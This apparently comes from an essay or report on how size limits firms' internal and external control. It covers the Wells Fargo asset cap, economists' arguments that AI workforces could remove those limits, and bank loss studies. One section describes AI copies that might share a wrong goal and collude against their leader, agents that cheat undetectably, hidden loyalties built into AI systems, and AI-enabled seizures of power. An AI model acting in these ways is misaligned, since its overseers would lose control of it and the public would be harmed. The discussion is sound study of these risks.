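Regulators can examine only a small part of what large firms do. Between 2010 and 2019, according to Cowgill and colleagues, the US antitrust authorities asked for further information on 2.2% to 3.9% of the mergers reported to them each year and let the rest through within 30 days. These figures can't show whether most of the mergers were harmless or the authorities had too few staff to check them. Zingales's comparison of lawyers exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a company's lawyers have to deal with all its contracts, patents and employees, while prosecutors can concentrate on the cases they choose.

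Sometimes the regulator knows more than the firm. Michael Hsu argued this in 2023 as acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the federal agency that supervises America's national banks. In *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*, he said that examiners draw on what their agency has seen at many banks over many years, which no single bank can match. He was responding to bank executives who roll their eyes at the idea that an examiner could understand their bank better than they do. He thought it a bad sign if examiners regularly found more problems than a bank's own risk staff did.

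A regulator can also make the firm find the missing information. It can order an independent review at the firm's expense and restrict the firm until the results are satisfactory. The regulator then needs only enough staff to judge the review, which is much less work than doing it. This helps even in a case like Facebook's, where the company could not trace its own data, because not knowing then costs the company money.

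### Banks that may be too big to manage

Hsu's speech was mainly about whether some banks had become too big to manage. The combined assets of the five largest American banks grew from about $3 trillion to more than $12 trillion in the twenty years to 2023. Hsu argued that a bank can become so big and complex that its controls fail too often even under good managers. New executives, better plans and more risk staff will then achieve little, and the bank has to sell or close some businesses. Like Downs and Williamson, Hsu made a claim about internal control, but he used it to reach a conclusion about external control, that regulators must be able to make such a bank smaller.

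Some of the trouble comes from thinking in percentages. A fault that affects 1% of customers harms 200 people at a bank with 20,000 customers and 700,000 at a bank with 70 million, but executives who see only the percentage may leave both faults to junior staff. Hsu added that large banks tend to blame a scandal on one bad employee and do not look for the same weakness elsewhere. Their leaders may come to dismiss examiners' findings as nit-picking. After a hurried merger, staff may also connect the old computer systems with manual workarounds that cause further mistakes.

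He described four steps that his agency was using:

1. Examiners privately tell the bank what it must fix.
2. If a serious problem remains, the agency issues a public order that courts can enforce, sometimes with a fine.
3. If the bank still misses its deadlines or breaks similar rules again, the agency considers limits on its growth or activities.
4. If that fails too, the agency considers making the bank sell some of its businesses.

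Hsu thought the last step was practical because the largest American banks already have to identify businesses they could sell quickly in a crisis.

He also uses the steps to tell an unmanageable bank from a badly managed one. A bank gets several chances to reform, and if it fails each time, he would presume that it is unmanageable. But a bank that could fix its problems might also fail repeatedly if it found the fines cheaper than the repairs. A limit on growth makes that choice more expensive, but it does not prove which kind of bank the regulator is facing. Customers suffer either way, but the difference matters for the argument about size, because breaking up a bank that refused to reform would not show that it had been too big to manage.

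Hsu relied mostly on his own experience as a supervisor, and he acknowledged that small banks can also have trouble managing themselves, usually when they grow quickly or the economy changes. A case already under way when he spoke gives a better idea of what a growth limit can do.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

In 2016 a scandal broke at Wells Fargo, the third-largest bank in the United States, whose staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced its response on February 2, 2018, in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). It said that the bank had pursued growth without managing its risks properly, and that serious problems had not reached the bank's board. It therefore barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and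 controls. The bank would also replace four directors within the year. Customers could still deposit and borrow.

The bank had 60 days to submit plans for better oversight and risk management, according to Wells Fargo's *CEO Sloan cites efforts well underway*. Outside reviewers would then check the work. The law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* that the cap would stay until the first of these reviews satisfied the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. The bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit that year, Schroeder and LaCapra reported in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (2018).

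Tim Sloan, Wells Fargo's chief executive, hoped to satisfy the Federal Reserve by September 2018. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that the bank moved the date to early 2019 and then to after the end of that year, before Sloan unexpectedly resigned in March 2019. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the asset cap on June 3, 2025, after seven years and four months. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 5, 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it and noted that the repairs had "spanned nearly a decade".

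The figures for the bank's assets come from Risk.net's *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*, Wells Fargo's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings* (2026) and a later statement by Wells Fargo (2026):

| Date | Total assets |
|---|---|
| End of 2017 (level of the cap) | $1.951 trillion |
| End of 2018 | $1.895 trillion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (average) | $2.080 trillion |
| First quarter of 2026 (average) | $2.168 trillion |
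| July 2026 | about $2.3 trillion |

The cap became stricter over time because it was fixed in dollars while American consumer prices rose by about 30%. In real terms, the most that Wells Fargo could own shrank by almost a quarter. About a year after the cap ended, the bank was 18% above the old limit. BNN Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income* (October 13, 2026) attributes a rise in the bank's third-quarter profit partly to a larger loan book.

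A regulator had constrained one of the world's largest banks for more than seven years without breaking it up. Dependence on Wells Fargo did not protect the bank, because the cap stopped its growth without affecting existing customers. Its knowledge of its own business did not protect it either, because it had to prove to outsiders that its controls worked. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the result to focused management, strong board oversight and "strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). If he is right, Wells Fargo was badly managed but not too big to manage, at least at $1.95 trillion. This does not show whether its controls will hold at $2.3 trillion.

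The case is less encouraging about speed, since seven years is a long time for customers to wait. A letter published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists further trouble at the bank, including a $385 million insurance settlement in 2019 and a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. The main evidence that the bank has reformed is the judgement of the regulator that supervised it throughout. Such caps are also rare. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls this one an "unprecedented punishment", so although it shows what a regulator can do, it is weaker evidence of how regulators usually act.

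The Federal Reserve also had advantages that few other regulators have. A bank needs official permission to operate, examiners visit it continually, and it regularly publishes its total assets. A regulator that wanted to cap the growth of a software company would first have to find a legal power to do so and a measure of size to cap.

### Regulators and AI developers

In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Sarah Myers West argues that a few firms control the computing power, data and labour needed to build AI at scale. She is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and formerly advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI. In her view, these firms have more economic power than many nations and have used it to keep policy from disrupting their business, so she asks whether any one country could restrain them. She gives no figures for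 the comparison with nations, and if it rests on revenue and GDP, it has the same fault as the popular rankings. Myers West does not think the firms' position is inevitable, and she sees an important role for national enforcement alongside international coordination.

Some regulators already have substantial powers on paper. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents, test the model, and request access to it, including its source code. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026. Their effectiveness depends partly on whether the Commission can hire people who understand what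 they are inspecting.

A cap like the one on Wells Fargo would be harder to design for an AI developer. A limit on the chips a company owns would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which mostly rent theirs, so the regulator would have to measure the computing power each developer uses. Even then, a developer could keep running its existing models and might improve them with methods that need no extra computing power. Delay is a more serious problem. A bank can refund wrongly charged customers even years later, but if an AI system caused irreparable harm, a penalty that took seven years to work would come too late.

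## The case that AI removes the limits on size

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth, but regulators seldom do this, so something else must stop most firms from growing. The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit gives a firm a strong reason to expand without limit. Economists have mostly explained the limits on firm size by saying that people are expensive to coordinate, because they communicate slowly, know things they cannot easily explain, and often prefer not to work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that these obstacles seem specific to humans. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. If this is right, firms could grow far larger than any today and still do what their leaders want.

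### Workers who share one aim

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, made an early version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a human can. Larger firms have an advantage in many industries, because they spread their fixed costs over more sales and because a larger network is more useful to its members. Merging two monopolies can also remove a markup. Suppose one company is the only maker of a battery, which costs it $2, and another is the only maker of the torch that uses it and has no other costs. Nobody will pay $12 for a torch, but each dollar off that price sells another thousand. The battery maker will charge $7, the torch maker will charge $9.50, and they will sell 2,500 torches. If they merge, they will charge $7, sell 5,000 and earn a third more than their combined profit before.

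Dai argued that human companies stop growing because their coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, largely because people want different things, so they hide what they know and their managers have to watch them. If every worker were a copy of one AGI and tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the copies would have no reason to deceive each other, and nearly all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear. Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused. He also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to beat markets, and he called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory, as he was doing.

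Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but objected that shared aims do not solve every problem of size. When he worked in large companies, the plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, even though he didn't disagree with it. Dai answered that a company whose workers all shared its aims could run each division almost as a separate firm, under a chief executive who looks for the rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai's answer explains how the firm could keep growing, but its chief executive would decide little of what the divisions did and would have to trust them to work out what she wanted.

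### One manager in many copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI could also remove the communication problem. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company in which AIs do all the work and management, though he is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will operate. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee about 200,000 employees, and much of what he knows about the company comes from filtered reports. Patel imagines copies of an AI Pichai replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. They could review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. The firm could also copy its best engineers, or a whole team that had worked well together.

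A central AI would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. The copies could exchange their internal representations, the numbers in which a model encodes information, instead of words. Patel thinks this would almost eliminate miscommunication. He also thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power for the central AI alone, because one good strategic decision can earn billions.

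If he is right, far less control would be lost between layers. In Williamson's model, if each superior has seven subordinates and each subordinate carries out 99% of what his superior wants, a firm with a billion workers would carry out about 90% of its leader's intention. If each subordinate carries out only 90%, a human firm of a thousand workers would carry out 69%. Ashby's limit would also loosen, because each copy would add to the leader's capacity to respond.

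Patel still doubts that one firm must take over the economy. Drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, he argues that a company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. If a company grew large enough to buy mostly from itself, it would have fewer outside prices to compare its costs with, and its plans could drift away from what customers want without anyone noticing.

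### Local knowledge and central decisions

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who cannot pass it all on. A shopkeeper knows which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, and a haulier knows which truck is about to return half empty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether his argument still holds once AI can record such knowledge and process it centrally.

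They model a business with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. A manager chooses how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify that effort, so it depends on what she expects to gain from it when she and headquarters divide the profits. If she owns the café and its ovens, she can bargain harder, because she could run it alone if the talks failed. Suppose nobody else can acquire her knowledge. The ovens are then useless without her, so headquarters gains nothing by owning them, and its ownership would give her less reason to learn. The business does better if the managers own the cafés, as Hayek's argument would suggest.

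AI may turn the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own. The choice then depends on two numbers. One, λ (lambda), is the factor by which the value of her effort rises when headquarters directs the cafés together. The other, α (alpha), is the fraction of that effort's value that she could obtain without headquarters. With N cafés, of which headquarters has the capacity to coordinate only K, central ownership is better if

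λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only 25, central direction must make the managers' effort 4.8 times as valuable. If it can coordinate all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. Central ownership can also be better when the condition fails, for example if headquarters' contribution is especially valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is raising K, since models can now read hundreds of pages or more at once and look up further facts as needed. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

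The prediction depends on AI helping headquarters more than it helps the managers. A café owner with a good AI adviser might no longer need a chain for her accounts, purchasing and advertising, which would raise α. If α were 0.8, central direction would have to make her effort 1.8 times as valuable, even if headquarters could coordinate every café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI favours decentralisation when it gives managers the knowledge that headquarters has, but they expect central control to prevail where the parts of a business depend strongly on each other. They model which arrangement produces more, and they assume that headquarters can get its decisions carried out.

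### Evidence from shops

Most of the evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes from retailing and from older software. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. One of the founders said the company had taken decisions away from the shops and that a manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart began to link its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Managers at headquarters then decided what each store would stock and how much.

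Large chains did well in the same period. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Retailing is a useful test because employment there concentrated almost as much as sales did, so the successful chains had many more people to direct. Computers seem to have helped them do it, though other changes, such as cheaper imports, may also have favoured the chains.

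Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow much more in sales than in staff. This fits the century of growth that Ma and colleagues describe, but it does not show that anyone gained control over more workers.

The review's one experiment with a modern language model in charge is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude make the key decisions for a small shop. Claude made some comically bad choices, and the shop failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can imagine a future version doing much better, but they do not predict one. They leave the question of whether firms centralise when they adopt AI to future research, so their main prediction is still untested.

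### How far firms might merge

Hanson based a similar prediction on the sizes of firms. A few firms dominate most product categories, while the sizes of firms across all categories roughly follow Zipf's law. He inferred from this that firms do badly when they handle too many kinds of product. If someone found a better way to manage diverse products, perhaps by using AI managers, firms around the world might merge into a few.

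He expects great concentration in a future economy of "ems", human minds copied into computers, where most workers would be copies of a few hundred people. Even then, he thinks probably no single firm, city or nation would hold more than a third of the total. This is a guess and does not follow from the mathematics. With the exponent of one half that he uses for a typical product category, the largest firm would hold 61%. A third would be enormous by present standards, since no company now earns even 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. But everyone else combined would still have twice as much, so rivals could restrain the largest firm if they acted together.

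AI might also help small firms trade with each other. In the economist Ronald Coase's theory, a firm does a job itself only when that costs less than buying it from someone else. If a shop can organise its own deliveries for $6 each or hire a courier for $5, it will hire the courier, and it will still do so if AI halves both costs. Patel expects costs inside firms to fall a great deal, but Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make market transactions much cheaper too, by searching for products and comparing prices. Firms will grow only if the cost of organising work inside them falls by more than the cost of buying it.

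Some decisions would probably stay local in any case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention work that depends on touch or reading a face, and rare cases with little data, such as an unusual disease. Distance can matter even when machines make every decision. A rover on Mars has to act alone because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, and a trading program may have only milliseconds to act. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, although local decisions may be worth more during a turbulent transition.

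An AI workforce also needs chips and electricity, which limit how many copies of a trained model a firm can run. Competition law is another obstacle, though Dai understood American merger law to forbid only mergers that would reduce competition, which might let monopolies in unrelated industries combine. Shah guessed that courts would follow the spirit of the law and block such mergers, but he wanted to ask a lawyer. He also expected existing institutions to keep restraining companies, and he worried more about a government that no longer answered to its people.

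### Faults that copies share

Copies of one AI may all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 10,000 human loan officers has a 1% chance of falling for a new kind of fraud. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 of them will fall for it, and almost certainly fewer than 150. If the officers are copies of one AI and always respond alike, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 will fall for it. The average loss is the same, but a bank that can easily absorb 100 bad loans might not survive 10,000. Hadfield and Koh point to the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. A shared fault is at least easy to correct once someone finds it, because the developer can update every copy at once.

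The copies may also have different goals from their leader. Developers train AI agents towards a goal, but Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what the agents have learned to pursue. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. Training a model for one job can therefore change its behaviour elsewhere, which is a problem for Patel's firm because it would train specialised copies for many narrow jobs. AI agents might also cheat in ways that no human could detect.

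Dai's argument holds only if the copies share their leader's aims as well as each other's. In a human company, a manager who plans to steal has to worry that an honest colleague will report him. If copies of one AI all acquired the same wrong aim, there might be no honest copy to report the others, and they would cooperate against their leader as smoothly as they would have worked for her.

### Employees who can refuse

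Even if the copies obeyed perfectly, an organisation's better control over its workforce could make it harder for outsiders to control. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers, points out that the leaders of such undertakings have to convince their workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Leaders with an AI workforce would not have to. Bostrom counted the absence of disgruntled employees, whom a competitor could hire away or bribe into informing, as an advantage for an AI system. For the same reason, a regulator who depends on tips from insiders would lose a source of information.

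Suppose a company plans something illegal, and each person who knows has one chance in a thousand of reporting it. The chance that somebody reports it is over 99% if 5,000 people know, but 2% if only 20 do. Real employees influence each other, so the difference is probably smaller, but a plan that needs only a few people is easier to keep secret.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) applied this reasoning to the state. A person who wants to seize power by force today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced those people, that leader would need hardly any human support, even in an established democracy. They also warned that the people who build AI systems for the military or government could give those systems secret loyalties, and that a few insiders might keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

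Employees are far from a perfect check. Wells Fargo staff opened the unauthorised accounts themselves, and soldiers have often carried out massacres when ordered to. Developers could also train AI systems to follow the law, and independent auditors could test them for secret loyalties, as 80,000 Hours proposes. An AI system trained this way might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a clerk who is afraid of losing his job. But a leader who controlled the training could remove this protection from every copy at once. A workforce that sometimes refuses its chief executive also falls short of the complete loyalty that Dai imagined.

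Owners may also lose control. Patel expects the conflict between a firm's managers and its shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Berle and Means had the same worry about companies with human managers. Shareholders could use AI to examine the accounts, but they would still depend on the managers for accurate data.

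### Leaders who lose their grip

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described a process they called gradual disempowerment, in which even the people at the top may lose control without a coup or an AI that suddenly disobeys. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, which did not depend on votes or contracts. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if AI companies paid most taxes, a government would have less self-interested reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

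Competition could then push leaders to hand over decisions too. A chief executive who insists on understanding every major decision will be slower than a rival who lets an AI system decide. If the rival does better, the chief executive's shareholders may press her to let an AI system decide as well. After some years she might no longer understand the business well enough to know when to overrule the system, even if she still has the formal power to do so and the company has been growing and profitable throughout.

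This is a forecast about AI that can replace most human work, so there is little direct evidence for or against it. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay spread out: AI might improve less than people expect, many firms might have equally good systems, and the people who hold power now, including voters, will try to keep it. These reasons are strongest while institutions still depend on human workers, who can strike or resign.

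A leader can also check a sample of decisions instead of all of them. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and she has time to examine 48, or about 0.5%. If 1% of the decisions are bad and she samples at random, she has a 38% chance of examining at least one bad decision each day, and a 99% chance within ten days. Her sample would probably miss a single disastrous decision. It helps with common bad decisions only if she can recognise them and can overrule them without losing out to rivals who let theirs stand.

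## What studies of organisations show about size and control

Large human organisations have existed long enough for researchers to count what goes wrong in them, which nobody can yet do for a giant firm staffed by AI. The best evidence comes from manufacturers and banks, and most of it concerns losses, misconduct or profit, which depend only partly on control.

### Counts, rates and severity

A large organisation will nearly always have more failures than a small one that is equally well controlled. Suppose each branch of a bank has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and the branches fail independently. A bank with 100 branches then has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of at least one failure in a year. A bank with 10,000 branches is almost certain to have one (99.995%) and would average about ten a year. Newspaper readers would see a new scandal at the larger bank about every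 five weeks, and at the smaller one about once a decade. They might conclude that the larger bank was out of control, although its branches are just as safe.

To find out whether size weakens control, researchers need to know how severe failures are and how many occur per branch, worker or dollar. A bank whose 10,000 clerks each lose $100 a year has far more failures than a bank where one trader loses $1 billion, but it loses $999 million less. The total number of failures still matters when a single failure does irreparable harm. A country with 10,000 warheads is more likely to lose one than a country with 100, even if both guard each warhead equally well.

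Soltes (2019), in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, examined the confidential records of several large multinational firms and found that each had confirmed, on average, more than two cases of financial misconduct a week. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* gives the figure as 121 a year, and contrasts it with one case every four years and four months. Soltes concluded that public enforcement statistics greatly understate serious misconduct, which suggests that outsiders see very little of what the firms know about.

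These figures do not show that large firms have worse control. In a firm with 100,000 employees, 121 cases would be about one for every 830 people, and Soltes gives no comparable rate for small firms. The figures also include only cases that somebody caught, so a firm with good internal control may record more cases than a firm that does not look for them.

Large firms seem to look harder for misconduct. In a survey by the law firm White & Case, 68% of companies with revenue above $10 billion tested whether employees knew how to report misconduct, compared with 34% of companies with revenue below $250 million. But faulty hotlines can stop employees from reporting what they see. Soltes tested company hotlines and found faults, such as a disconnected phone line, at a fifth of firms, according to ProMarket.

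NAVEX (2026), a vendor of compliance services, published a median rate of 1.65 internal reports per 100 employees for 2025. But these reports are allegations, and their rate depends on how willing people are to make them. No official figures show the actual rate of misconduct, because the American government does not try to measure corporate crime, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*.

### A test on American manufacturers

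Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested a theory that Williamson published in 1975, which was broader than his 1967 model of control loss. In this theory, growth causes four problems. Employees feel less committed, senior managers lose touch and become hard to remove, pay depends more on rank than on merit, and information gets distorted between layers. Economies of scale, a divisional structure and a focus on related businesses help offset these problems.

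The sample was 784 publicly traded American manufacturers with sales above $500 million in 1998. None of the four problems can be observed directly, so Canbäck chose a stand-in for each and estimated how strongly it was associated with growth and profitability. The last two columns show how many standard deviations growth and profitability change when the problem increases by one standard deviation.

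| Problem | Stand-in | Firms with data | Growth | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak commitment | Labour cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Insulated managers | Officers' tenure; company age | 163; 638 | −0.61 | −0.47 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 | −0.37 |
| Distorted communication | Number of hierarchical levels | 386 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

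Canbäck reads the results as confirming Williamson's theory, and he also found that the four problems together increase with size. But only two of the eight effects in the table are statistically distinguishable from zero, the effect of insulated managers on growth and the effect of weak incentives on profitability. The number of levels, the measure closest to the argument of Tullock, Downs and Williamson's earlier model, had no clear effect on growth or profitability. Canbäck calls this part of the test inconclusive, with a p-value of 21%. The test may have missed an effect, because half of the firms had no data on levels and a count of levels does not measure how much distortion each one adds.

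The stand-in measures are the weakest part of the study. A drug company spends more on research than a steel mill, whatever its incentives, and high wages may reflect skill instead of low morale. The statistical model also fits the data poorly. Its chi-square, a measure of misfit, is more than nine times its degrees of freedom, while a common rule of thumb is that it should be less than five times. Canbäck recommended repeating the work within a single industry.

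A sample of large firms from one year also leaves out those that grew, lost control and then went bankrupt or were bought. In his doctoral thesis, Canbäck (2002) ran part of the analysis with and without an adjustment for this survivor bias. No American business at the time employed more than a million people, which he took as a sign of some limit on size. Amazon has since passed that number, so any limit is higher than it appeared in 2002.

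Canbäck concludes that the benefits and drawbacks of size tend to cancel out, so a large firm's size has no strong direct relationship with its performance. But economies of scale may offset the effect of a great deal of lost control on performance without restoring any of that control.

### Losses at the largest American banks

Banks allow a better test because they are in one industry and the largest must report their *operational losses* to the Federal Reserve. These are losses caused by failures of processes, people or systems, or by outside events. Examples are a fine for mis-selling, a theft by a clerk and a payment sent twice. Ordinary bad loans and bad investments do not count.

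In *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020) used confidential reports of operational losses at 38 banks with assets between $50 billion and $2.5 trillion. The reports covered 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 each from 2001 to 2016. The average bank lost $265 per quarter for each million dollars of assets. After controlling for each bank's lines of business, capital, loan losses and past operational losses, they found that 1% more assets was associated with 1.2% higher operational losses.

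If losses grow as assets to the power 1.2, losses per dollar grow as assets to the power 0.2:

| Assets, relative to the smaller bank | Total losses | Losses per dollar of assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 10 times | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 50 times | 109 times | 2.2 times |

In the last row, which covers the whole range of the sample, the largest bank would lose about 109 times as much as the smallest, but most of that difference comes from having fifty times the assets. Only the remaining factor of 2.2 is evidence of weaker control. Another version of the analysis, which uses losses per dollar of assets directly, gives a steeper slope. There, a bank three times as large loses $107 more per million dollars of assets each quarter. That increase is 40% of the average loss, whereas the power of 1.2 would give an increase of about 25%.

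Almost 80% of the money lost, $213.9 billion, came from failures towards clients, faulty products and improper business practices, and this category accounts for nearly all of the link between losses and size. Internal fraud, in which employees cheat the bank or evade its rules, is the clearest case of staff escaping their managers' control, but it had no significant link with size. Managers may have ordered the faulty products themselves, so the result is at least as much about external control as about internal control.

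The size of a legal loss also depends on people outside the bank, such as prosecutors, who may demand more from a bank that can pay more. Mergers complicate the comparison too. JPMorgan Chase paid over $13 billion in settlements for risky mortgages that Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual had sold before the 2008 crisis. JPMorgan bought both firms during the crisis, so those losses are weak evidence of how well it controlled its own staff.

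At the largest banks, heavy losses in the previous three years predicted more losses, while at the smaller banks in the sample they tended to be followed by lower losses. This fits the view that large banks are slow to reform, although a bank that expects a government rescue may also have less reason to reform. Larger banks' losses also rose more in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, when the financial system was least able to absorb them.

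Curti and colleagues also counted extreme losses, the worst 0.1% relative to a bank's assets, and found them more often at larger banks. The increase is small, and a heavy tail in the distribution of losses could explain it without any loss of control. Suppose ten equal banks merge. The new bank has ten times as many losses, but each must be ten times as large to count as extreme. If the sizes of losses follow Zipf's law, extreme losses are as frequent at the merged bank as at each of the original ten. If the tail is slightly heavier, they are more frequent. Whatever their cause, such losses matter to outsiders, because Berger, Curti and colleagues (2018) found in *Operational Risk Is More Systemic than You Think* that operational losses at large American banks threaten financial stability.

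Showing that size causes the higher losses is harder. To rule out an unmeasured trait of the individual bank as the cause, Curti and colleagues predicted each bank's assets from the losses or staff numbers of the three banks nearest to it in size. The link held, but the method is weak because those three banks are about as large as the bank itself, so a trait that large banks share, such as an aggressive sales culture, would still affect the result. The 38 banks also all took part in a 2017 regulatory test, so the sample leaves out banks that had collapsed by then. The version published in 2022 uses 34 banks and reaches the same conclusion.

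Curti and colleagues offer two explanations, complexity and the expectation of a rescue. Banks with more subsidiaries, more lines of business or greater importance to the financial system had higher losses per dollar. However, they used these measures in place of size rather than alongside it, and a very large bank usually scores high on all of them.

### Banks that became more complex

*Business complexity and risk management* (Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, 2021) uses changes in American banking law as a natural experiment to separate complexity from size. From 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act kept commercial banks out of most of the securities business. In 1987 the Federal Reserve began to let banks own "Section 20" subsidiaries, which could do some of this business as long as it brought in only a small share of their revenue. The Federal Reserve raised the limit from 10% to 25% of revenue in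 1996, and Congress abolished it in 1999.

Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang reasoned that banks already in the securities business would take most advantage of the new freedom. In an earlier draft (2016), they report that this happened. The share of assets outside banking rose from about 5.6% to 8.8% at banks with a Section 20 subsidiary, and fell from 2.3% to 1.9% at other banks. If complexity weakens control, operational failures should have risen most at banks with these subsidiaries.

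Between 1994–1996 and 2000–2002, the number of failures at these banks rose by about 1.5 more than at banks that had not diversified, according to figures that Ozdagli, Chernobai and Wang (2018) presented at a Federal Reserve conference. At banks that had diversified in other ways, it rose by only 0.05 more. Taking account of each bank's assets changed the main result only from 1.527 to 1.533. Size had a much smaller effect of its own, with a doubling of assets adding about 0.13 failures on the same scale.

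Several checks support the result. A comparison of 1991–1993 with 1994–1996 shows no significant sign that the two groups were already moving apart. Failures also rose more at these banks than at securities firms, which the old rules had never restricted. Failures became more common even in ordinary banking, so the risk of the new business cannot fully explain the rise. The new business seems to have left managers with less attention for their existing work.

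Ozdagli and colleagues attribute the increase in failures to poor management rather than a deliberate bet, because the extra risk did not bring the banks lastingly better returns. They put the cost at about half a billion dollars of shareholder value a year for each bank with a Section 20 subsidiary. The attribution to poor management is less secure than the finding that failures rose. The 2016 draft found that the usual measures of performance typically improved, and weak returns could also result from a deliberate bet that failed.

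The data come from a commercial database of failures that became public. It over-represents prominent banks, because journalists and regulators watch them more closely, but the result held when the researchers allowed for media coverage. Failures took about four years on average to come to light, so the researchers left out any that began after 2005.

This is the most direct evidence so far that complexity matters independently of size, as Ashby and Perrow would expect. But it covers only one kind of complexity, adding new lines of business, in one industry. The banks with Section 20 subsidiaries were also unusual from the start, and a bank with few subsidiaries and a simple balance sheet might have coped better with the same new business.

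### Management quality and firm size

The World Management Survey gives a more favourable picture of larger firms. Its interviewers ask managers about 18 practices and score each from 1 to 5. Several of these practices help with internal control, such as tracking what happens in the firm and acting when results miss a target. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) uses scores for over 11,000 firms in 34 countries. Firms with better scores are larger and more productive, grow faster and are more likely to survive, according to Bloom and Van Reenen, quoted in the blog post *How Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries*. The post adds that government firms have the worst scores, as Tullock and Downs would have predicted.

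However, firms may grow because they are well managed, rather than become well managed because they are large. In a 2015 draft, Bloom and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the differences between countries to markets that reward better-managed firms with more business. Suppose a country has two firms with 500 employees each, one with a management score of 2 and the other with a score of 4. The average worker is in a firm with a score of 3. If customers move to the better firm until it employs 900 people and the other employs 100, the average rises to 3.8, although neither firm's management has changed. In a 2012 draft, Bloom and colleagues found a closer link between size and management where competition was stronger, which fits this explanation.

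Selection of this kind can hide the damage that growth does. Suppose growing tenfold lowers a firm's management score by half a point, but only firms that start a full point above the rest grow that much. The large firms then score half a point higher than the small ones, even though each was better managed before it grew. A researcher who compared large firms with small ones would conclude that size improves management.

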